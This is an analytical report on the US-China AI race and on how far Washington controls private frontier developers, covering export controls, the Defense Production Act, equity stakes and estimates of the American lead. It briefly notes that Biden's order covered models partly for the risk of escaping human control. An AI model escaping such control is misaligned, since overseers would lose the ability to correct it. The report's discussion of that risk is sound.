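# The US-China AI race and the choice between government control and private development in the United States

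## The question and how American AI development is organised

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, companies build the most capable general AI models. The main ones, usually called frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They own their models and decide what to build and when to release it, while the federal government buys from them, supports them and sets some limits. This arrangement is called private-led development.

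Officials in Washington often defend private AI development by pointing to foreign competition, especially from China. They argue that companies work faster than government, that rules slow companies down, and that a slower United States would lose its position. When President Trump revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, officials wrote in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI" and that the country had to "act decisively to retain leadership". The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump issued eleven months later, begins with American "dominance across many domains" and then turns to removing barriers for the industry. In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted in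 The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*.

This defence depends on the claim that fear of losing to China leads Washington to leave AI to private companies. Official statements cannot show whether this is true, because an administration that preferred private enterprise for other reasons would say much the same things. Washington left search engines and social networks to private companies even when no foreign rival was close.

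### Three accounts of what the fear does

Supporters of the company account accept the claim as stated. They argue that companies have the engineers and the money and regularly release products, so a government that fears falling behind removes obstacles for them. Segal gives similar advice in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He sees the stable relationship between the Chinese state and its technology firms as an advantage for Beijing, and he wants Washington to respond by building strong relations with American firms and keeping rules that support innovation.

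On the state account, the same fear leads to more government control. If a model can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and the government expects its rival to have one too, it will not leave decisions about the model to a company's board. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four developments that could push Washington towards much closer control: a Chinese breakthrough, a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a training run that regulators learn about too late, and military dependence on the models. Only the first requires a Chinese rival, so a growing government role does not by itself show that fear of China caused it.

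The rationalisation account holds that people use fear of China to support positions they already have. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a position that can be argued without that fear. Its paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opens by observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control, a premise that would hold even if China had no AI industry. The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further and calls the China threat a performance by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular build-out. Its evidence is mostly polling, such as a Gallup finding that 71% of Americans oppose local data centres, which shows a motive for exaggerating the threat but does not prove that they did so.

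Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* makes a similar argument without alleging bad faith. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones in evaluations throughout the previous year, yet people still described China as catching up. She concludes that the difficulty is largely psychological, because anxiety leads people to believe selective evidence, and that "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

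The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| What to look at | Company account | State account | Rationalisation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington after a Chinese advance | Lifts rules and helps companies get power, land and chips | Demands more access, security or control | Each camp repeats the remedy it already favoured |
| Washington when the American lead looks comfortable | Finds it easier to pass binding rules | Feels less pressure to take control | Positions stay where they were |
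| People who worry most about China | Oppose binding rules more than others do | Favour a government role more than others do | Differ by party, interest or ideology more than by worry |
| Earlier technological rivals | Washington turned to companies | Washington built public programmes | Washington followed the economic doctrine of the day |
| Cases where the China argument would cost its user something | The user sticks to it | The user sticks to it | The user drops it |

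Policy that ignores the measured lead best fits the rationalisation account, but it could also come from the sincere anxiety that Qian describes, in which case fear would still be shaping policy. Timing can help distinguish the two, because somebody who opposed AI regulation before worrying about China did not adopt that position because of China. Each account may well be right about a different part of policy, with fear strengthening the case for private ownership of models and for state control over chip sales.

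### Steps of government control

Between leaving companies alone and taking them over lie several intermediate arrangements, and the United States has tried or threatened most of them.

1. No special rules. AI companies answer only to the general law on fraud, liability and competition. The federal government moved close to this position when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.
2. Voluntary commitments. An executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day channel through which frontier developers can let the government examine a model before release, and it rejected a licensing regime. Officials presented it as part of an effort to make the country the global leader in AI, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
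3. Mandatory rules. Since 2022 Washington has restricted the export of the most powerful AI chips to China. These export controls bind the sellers of chips and leave the developers of models largely alone.
4. Contracts and security conditions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use", as the legal publication Lawfare reported. Anthropic's contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a dispute followed.
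5. Equity stakes. The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.
6. Compulsion. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms.
7. Public ownership or seizure. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful. No president has tried this with an AI developer.

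A government does not have to take these steps in order. Over a few weeks in early 2026, Anthropic faced a fight over contract terms and a threat of compulsion, although its models needed no licence. A higher step does not always give the government more power over the technology. A shareholder with a tenth of a company may have less say over its product than a large customer who dictates the terms of use.

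Private-led development is also distinct from light regulation. Pharmaceutical companies own their drugs but may not sell a new one until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Political argument about AI tends to confuse the two. Biden's order left every model in private hands and required developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government, yet the Trump White House described this as "government control over AI development and deployment". Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, observe that the same administration, elected on cutting regulation, attempted what was probably the most far-reaching act of AI regulation in American history. Evidence that companies are faster than a state laboratory would therefore support private ownership, but it would not show whether a testing requirement slows those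 companies enough to matter.

### The Defense Production Act and soft nationalisation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president several separate powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three surviving parts of the Act. Title I lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III funds loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production needed for national defence. Title VII contains definitions and assorted powers, including voluntary agreements with industry.

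Under Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips meet these conditions more easily than a finished model, because a developer can serve another customer without rebuilding the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, wrote that the legality of Hegseth's threat depended on exactly what the Pentagon was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities did not consistently favour either side. Title I much more clearly covers an order to serve the government first than an order to rebuild a model without its safeguards. No court had to decide the matter, because by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped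 the threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Congress let the Act's power to take property expire in 1953, along with its powers to set prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Because of that and the 1952 steel ruling, the government would probably need a new law to take over a frontier developer by force. The Act's remaining powers are temporary. A stopgap funding measure extends the Act to 11 December 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would renew it for five years and limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Presidents have lately used the Act more to provide money than to issue orders. In October 2026, Trump invoked it to offer financial incentives for oil production and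 refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

Equity stakes have a different legal basis because the companies agree to them. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* uses this consent to distinguish the recent deals from Truman's seizure, although some companies may have agreed under duress. The federal government now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst objects that the administration acquired them without approval from Congress. Trump answered "I might" when asked whether the government might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,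 had already discussed offering the government 5% of the company. His stated purpose, which was unrelated to China, was to let the public share in the profits of AI.

Soft nationalisation means that a government gains influence over private developers through contracts, security rules, equity stakes or emergency powers, without taking them over. The Cairo Review article predicts that it will advance in stages. The government would first learn what developers are doing through reports and evaluations. It would then permit some training runs and releases only on certain conditions, and later bring developers into classified work and military supply. Outright nationalisation would come only if these arrangements failed or a crisis struck. The article concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way. That is hard to dispute under this definition, but the definition is broad enough to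 include an ordinary procurement contract. A stricter test is whether the government can stop or change a model's release against the developer's wishes.

### Who owns and pays for American AI

Frontier developers own the models, while Nvidia and AMD design the chips on which much of the industry depends. The government holds no shares in either chip company, but it takes a portion of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for allowing the sales, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains. This gives the Treasury a financial interest in supplying the rival that officials cite as the danger. In November 2026, the White House helped restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. Trump justified this intervention in a private company's choice of leader by saying that keeping Huang there was imperative for the American lead over China. He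 then remarked that it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy a stake in the company.

Private firms also own most of the data centres. Developers rent computing power from a few large cloud companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. The Cairo Review article suggests that these companies could become regulators of a sort, since they can see what runs on their machines and alert officials. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, in May 2025, and China had 15%.

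The gap between government and private funding is even larger for research. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. The 33 to 1 ratio is somewhat overstated because the federal figure excludes military research, the years differ, and private investment covers much besides research. Companies would still be far ahead if the ratio were several times smaller. Any government project would therefore have to start from the companies' staff, models and machines, or find far more money than the government now spends on AI research.

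### China's mixture of companies and state

China's leading models come from companies too. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance finance theirs from other businesses, whereas DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise funds, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The state requires developers to register their models, directs public purchasing, backs the chip foundry SMIC and has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip so that companies buy domestic ones. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls this mix of private companies and state control "managed pluralism". Observers disagree about how tight the control is. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command and directs private effort towards its goals. The Cairo Review article uses the term "state steering" and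 explains that Beijing avoids tighter control because a laboratory that lost its best engineers because of bureaucracy could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

The usual picture of American AI development as private also needs correcting. Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* describes federal departments that buy stakes in companies and promise to use state power to raise the value of those stakes, and a president who personally brokers deals. China still supervises its companies much more closely. The two countries differ in the degree and method of state involvement, but American policy in 2026 has narrowed the difference.

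### What counts as a race, and as safety investment

In an AI race, each side gains from being ahead and adjusts its speed to what it believes the other is doing, whether or not that belief is correct. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress. Americans may therefore be speeding up to beat a rival that is partly pursuing different goals. American developers also race each other. A company that cuts testing short to beat a domestic competitor would have the same reason to do so without China, so haste alone is not evidence that it fears losing to China.

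Safety investment means the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to making a model safe instead of making it more capable or releasing it sooner. Safety work overlaps with commercial work, because a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The trade-off is clearest with time, since a rival can catch up during an extra month of testing.

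In his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He argued that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. On this view, the lead determines how much time pacing can give to safety work. Qian points out that one way to extend the lead is to tighten export controls, which hold China back, but another is to speed up American development, which uses up the time that pacing was meant to provide.

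## Measurements of the American lead over China

Analysts usually express the American lead as the number of months between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months. They come from organisations that test different models on different tasks, so they are not interchangeable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one Capabilities Index. The US government tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated the gap on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and The Decoder's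 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the estimate. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the two countries' best models, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the latest result. Dan Wang, a writer on China, gives his own round figures in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

| Source | Date | What it compares | American lead |
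|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models from 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on one index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Reported in 2026 | Open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
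| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | Performance of the best models | 2.7% |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | 12 November 2026 | The author's own summary | 6 to 9 months |

### Why the measures disagree

A gap of a few per cent between the scores of American and Chinese models can amount to many months of progress. In Epoch AI's table for December 2025, the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, which is less than 6% lower. Epoch AI estimates that the best score in the world rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8.7 points takes more than seven months. The scores are uncertain, and the ranges for these two models overlap slightly.

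Percentage gaps also look small on tests that the models have nearly mastered. On one mathematics competition set, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI uses a method from school examinations to combine such results. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are more than twelve times as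 high.

The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, a model about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. However, outsiders cannot fully repeat CAISI's evaluation because some of the tests on which DeepSeek did worst are private.

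The lead in months can also vary widely with the counting method, because new models appear at intervals and rarely have equal scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest one below it, or between smooth lines drawn through both countries' results. Epoch AI puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months and eight points behind closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months.

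Not all open-weight models are Chinese, since OpenAI and Google have released some, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. But when the best open model is Chinese, as CAISI thought GLM-5.2 probably was in June, China is at most as far behind as that model. The four-month figure therefore suggests that Chinese developers may have come closer in 2026 than the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured through December 2025.

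Release dates understate the American lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which adds two months to the lead to account for this. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the gap at two to three months, less than any estimate in the table, but cites no test.

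The American lead in money and chips is far larger. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford's index. The Chinese figure must leave out a lot, because Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares only the top developers and puts the ratio at 16 to 1, according to ChinaTalk. IFP expects a 16-fold advantage to produce a lead of only about 13 months, because each further step in ability takes several times more computing power than the last.

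### Whether China is running the same race

A lag in months is most informative if both countries are trying to do the same thing. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which expands on his Brookings article about China's several AI races for a House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that raises output in factories, hospitals and laboratories. He argues that they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

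Chan describes three contests into which Chinese companies put more of their effort: efficiency, adoption and robotics. For efficiency, they favour designs that use only part of the model for each piece of text, and they store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On adoption, most leading Chinese developers give their models away, and these have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now releases some, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In robotics, the Chinese firm Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that Beijing, for diplomatic reasons, wants models cheap enough for other countries to adopt.

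Chinese developers' shortage of chips is a simpler explanation for much of this evidence. Chan himself says that they pursue efficiency largely out of necessity. He also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI and that Chinese laboratories, like American ones, are working on coding and on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. A co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai) has promised a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with powerful hacking abilities, by the end of 2026. The think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the two countries differ in direction but argues that talk of different races hides harder questions, such as how well each can spread and finance the technology.

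Chinese officials seem to care most about the use of AI across the economy, while several leading Chinese developers also want to match the best American models. Americans have reason to expect Chinese competition at the frontier, though they may overestimate how much of China's national effort goes into it.

### What being first is worth

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, doubts there is anything to win in the AI race. In an interview published in Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he says the race has no finish line and compares the best models to ever faster cars. A top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver but to hardly anyone else. Similarly, the very best model may matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while most users can manage with a much weaker one. He points out, however, that AI companies' valuations and spending are based on the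 assumption that the winner will take most of the market.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead in AGI would last. He models two economies and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Each gap has a natural rate of change, which is negative if imitation closes it and positive if the leader's advantage feeds on itself. Writing λₓ for the rate of the technology gap and λ_z for that of the deployment gap, one condition for the follower to catch up is

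λₓ + λ_z < 0.

If both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the sum is −0.4 and this condition holds. If the leader's AI then begins to improve itself, raising λₓ to 0.3, the sum becomes 0.1 and even a small lead keeps growing.

In the model, a lead can also become permanent without self-improving AI. Wide use can generate data that improves the technology, better technology brings wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, but these feedbacks are strong enough to push the two economies apart over 20 years. The follower can delay or prevent this kind of dominance if it acts early, but it has much less chance of doing so against self-improving AI.

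Thousands of simulations with early advantages of 3 to 24 months produced both convergence and lasting dominance. They cannot show which is more likely, because there is no historical precedent for the strength of the main feedbacks and Sytsma had to try values from zero to one. He also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that developers can keep it under control. A seven-month lead could be almost worthless if Furman is right, or the start of permanent dominance if the feedbacks are strong. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would do more to settle the matter than another measurement of the gap. Formal models of races, by contrast, are used to study how the size of a lead affects the risks that developers take.

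### Why China seems close whatever the benchmarks show

Qian names six perceived strengths behind the belief that China is always catching up. Three are needed to build AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three concern what happens once a model is built: commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, or the spread of AI through the economy.

Qian notes that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, in response to people who point to researchers who have returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have fewer chips for experiments. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of the country's supply.

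Raw data matters less than it did, which weakens the argument that surveillance gives Chinese developers an advantage by providing more training material. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, the stage that uses most raw data, took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. Developers now spend much more on later training with specialised data, and the industry that produces such data is still young in China.

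The perceptions that China is strong in commercialisation, open-weight use and diffusion all lead to the argument that a slower United States would give up its one advantage, which is at the frontier. The evidence for these perceptions is uneven. American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, which undercuts the claim about commercialisation. China does have a strength in open models. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Much of the case on diffusion rests on Beijing's plans, and Qian warns against mistaking ambitions for achievements.

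Qian judges the three inputs by whether they would matter during a temporary slowdown. Her replies are convincing over that period but weaker over a decade. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it would have almost every other advantage if it could solve its shortage of computing power. He has changed his mind, partly because the computing gap is widening and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another ten years to come close to American ones. Someone less sure of that estimate could accept the benchmark results and still worry about China's electricity and engineers.

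### DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The clearest case of perceptions changing more than capabilities came in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download it. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* mentions comparisons with the US-Soviet space race. Qian thinks many people are still living in the "DeepSeek shock".

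R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024 and its o1 had scored 142.7 in December, so R1 was between one and four months behind, depending on which of the two it is compared with. This was unusually close, but by the end of 2025 the gap between the two countries' best models had grown from about three points to almost nine. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found them behind American models in performance, cost and security.

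The surprise still had some basis. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and R1 scored almost 14 points higher. Observers who had assumed that a chip shortage would keep China years behind had good reason to change their minds, but not to conclude that China had caught up.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a harder test of Qian's reading. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat two current American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the evaluator Arena's rankings for front-end coding, which means building what users see on a screen. In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. However, Arena's rankings are based on which answers users prefer, and K3 did much worse on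 tasks with a definite result. The Decoder reported that it was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software weaknesses, in line with the British estimate that open models lag by four to seven months.

The headline about an erased lead was therefore wrong as a general claim, as similar claims about R1 had been. But K3 is also evidence that more had changed than American anxiety. The British estimate of how far open models lag had fallen by two to three months since early 2025, and Chinese developers were now ahead on one kind of paid work. Even a steady lag can become more worrying as models become more dangerous, because hacking abilities now confined to a few American companies could be free to download within a year.

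The two releases can help test whether fear drives American policy. Alarm rose sharply when each came out, while the measured gap moved slowly and, after R1, in America's favour. A policy change soon after either release would more likely be a response to perceived danger than to the measured lead.

### Distillation and access to chips

American officials and companies attribute part of China's progress to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese companies, about 13 million of them to MiniMax, and in September it reported another 151 million by Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk. The State Department told its diplomats in April to raise the matter with foreign governments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's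 technology.

According to The Decoder, K3's poor cyber results support the accusation. This evidence is weak, because Moonshot would have seen a similar pattern if it had focused its own training on coding. Much of the stronger evidence comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Chan accepts that the campaigns took place but says distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise original work in Chinese technical papers. Chinese commentators tend to dispute the principle. According to Trivium China, China now argues that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trade practice.

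IFP's estimate, the most specific, is that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that the American advantage in computing power should produce. That leaves roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes. The calculation relies on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1. If the estimate is about right, Chinese developers would have less to learn from whenever American developers slowed down, which would somewhat weaken Amodei's claim that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

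Chip access is a competing explanation. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which is less capable than the H100 that American export controls kept from it, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Chan thinks smuggled chips and computing power in other countries have probably helped Chinese developers stay close, along with efficiency and distillation. IFP's 16 to 1 ratio already includes computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad, but smuggled chips are hard to count, and the true ratio is lower if there are many of them.

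The next year or two may help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences, such as hiding a model's full reasoning, have cut the data lost to distillers by 90% to 99%. If distillation had been shortening the Chinese lag by six months and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and a developer can still copy the code a model writes without seeing its reasoning.

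## Federal policy documents from 2021 to 2025

American officials and advisers have cited competition with China to argue for public research money, export controls, a crash programme to build AGI and the removal of AI rules. Several of the measures that officials justified this way between 2021 and 2025 reduced companies' freedom, which is some evidence against the view that fear of China leads Washington to leave AI to companies.

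### The 2021 commission and public research money

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. According to VentureBeat, the commissioners presented China as the first country since the Second World War to challenge American technological dominance in a way that threatened economic and military power.

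The commissioners wanted the government to spend much more on AI. They called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment", compared the effort to building the interstate highways, and expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also proposed doubling non-defence AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress fell far short of this, and by Segal's figures such funding was about $3.3 billion in 2025. The commissioners did not propose public ownership of companies or their models, and several commissioners worked for firms that sell the computing power researchers would need.

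### Export controls on chips

Of the measures in this period, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) most clearly cites China as its reason. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. Bureau officials wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. They also noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. They considered the matter so urgent that they put controls on chip-making equipment into force at once and invited public comment afterwards.

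Under the rule, sellers need a licence to send China chips above a set level of performance, or computers that contain them. They also need one for some products made abroad with American technology. Americans need a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for, because Beijing has deliberately blurred the line between civilian and military industry. Officials review most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless there is a strong reason not to. But they judge applications individually for chip-making equipment going to factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or certain friendly countries.

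The government thus gained a veto over much of Nvidia's business. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to fall just below the limits. When officials tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the even weaker H20.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau issued a much broader rule. It would have required licences to export chips to most of the world and to export the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials argued that it would stifle American innovation and offend friendly countries.

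### Biden's reporting duty and security memorandum

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the government new powers over AI developers without presenting China as the reason. In the order's statement of purpose, President Biden wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead". He also committed the government to promoting safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors".

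The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection against theft, who held a model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

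The reporting duty did not let officials stop a training run or a release. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that Biden drew the authority for it from a Cold War defence law, although broader worries, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, motivated his order. That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but the order defines the models it covers largely by security dangers that an American model could pose without any Chinese competition: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control.

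A year later the competitive argument was more prominent. Biden (2024) warned in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it failed to act with "responsible speed". He directed officials to ease permits for data centres, speed up visas for AI specialists and protect American developers from foreign spies. The government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, would test models before release, but only if developers agreed.

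Biden gave a practical reason for relying on companies. They largely held the computing power and expertise behind recent progress, and the change had happened "mostly outside of Government". His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made the same point in a speech quoted in CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Sullivan also argued that safety work would help the government move faster, because agencies hesitate to use systems they do not trust. That is plausible for the adoption of finished models, but a developer might still lose time to a rival while testing a new one.

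Biden again offered help to private builders in an order on AI infrastructure, which the Federal Register (2025) published three days before he left office. He wrote that the country had to remain "competitive in the global economy" and offered companies federal land on which to build data centres at their own expense. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land.

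### The "Manhattan Project-like" proposal of 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains the strongest official call for a national AGI programme. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 commissioners, chosen by both parties, approved the report that November. In the first of their 32 recommendations, they asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

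The name suggests a government laboratory, but the two specific actions they recommended would have relied on private firms:

- Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
- The defence secretary would give items needed for AI a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the rules that implement Title I of the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

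Multiyear contracts matter because Congress normally approves money one year at a time, and a company is more likely to build an expensive data centre for a customer committed for longer. The DX rating would have helped developers get scarce chips and equipment ahead of the suppliers' other customers. The recommendation does not mention federal ownership of models or a federal workforce of researchers. In the original Manhattan Project, by contrast, the government owned the main plants, even those that companies ran.

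The commissioners therefore proposed something between a very large procurement programme and soft nationalisation. The contracts would have determined how much control the government gained. The commissioners did not specify who would own the resulting AGI or who could delay its release. Although the programme's whole purpose was speed, they also set no safety conditions.

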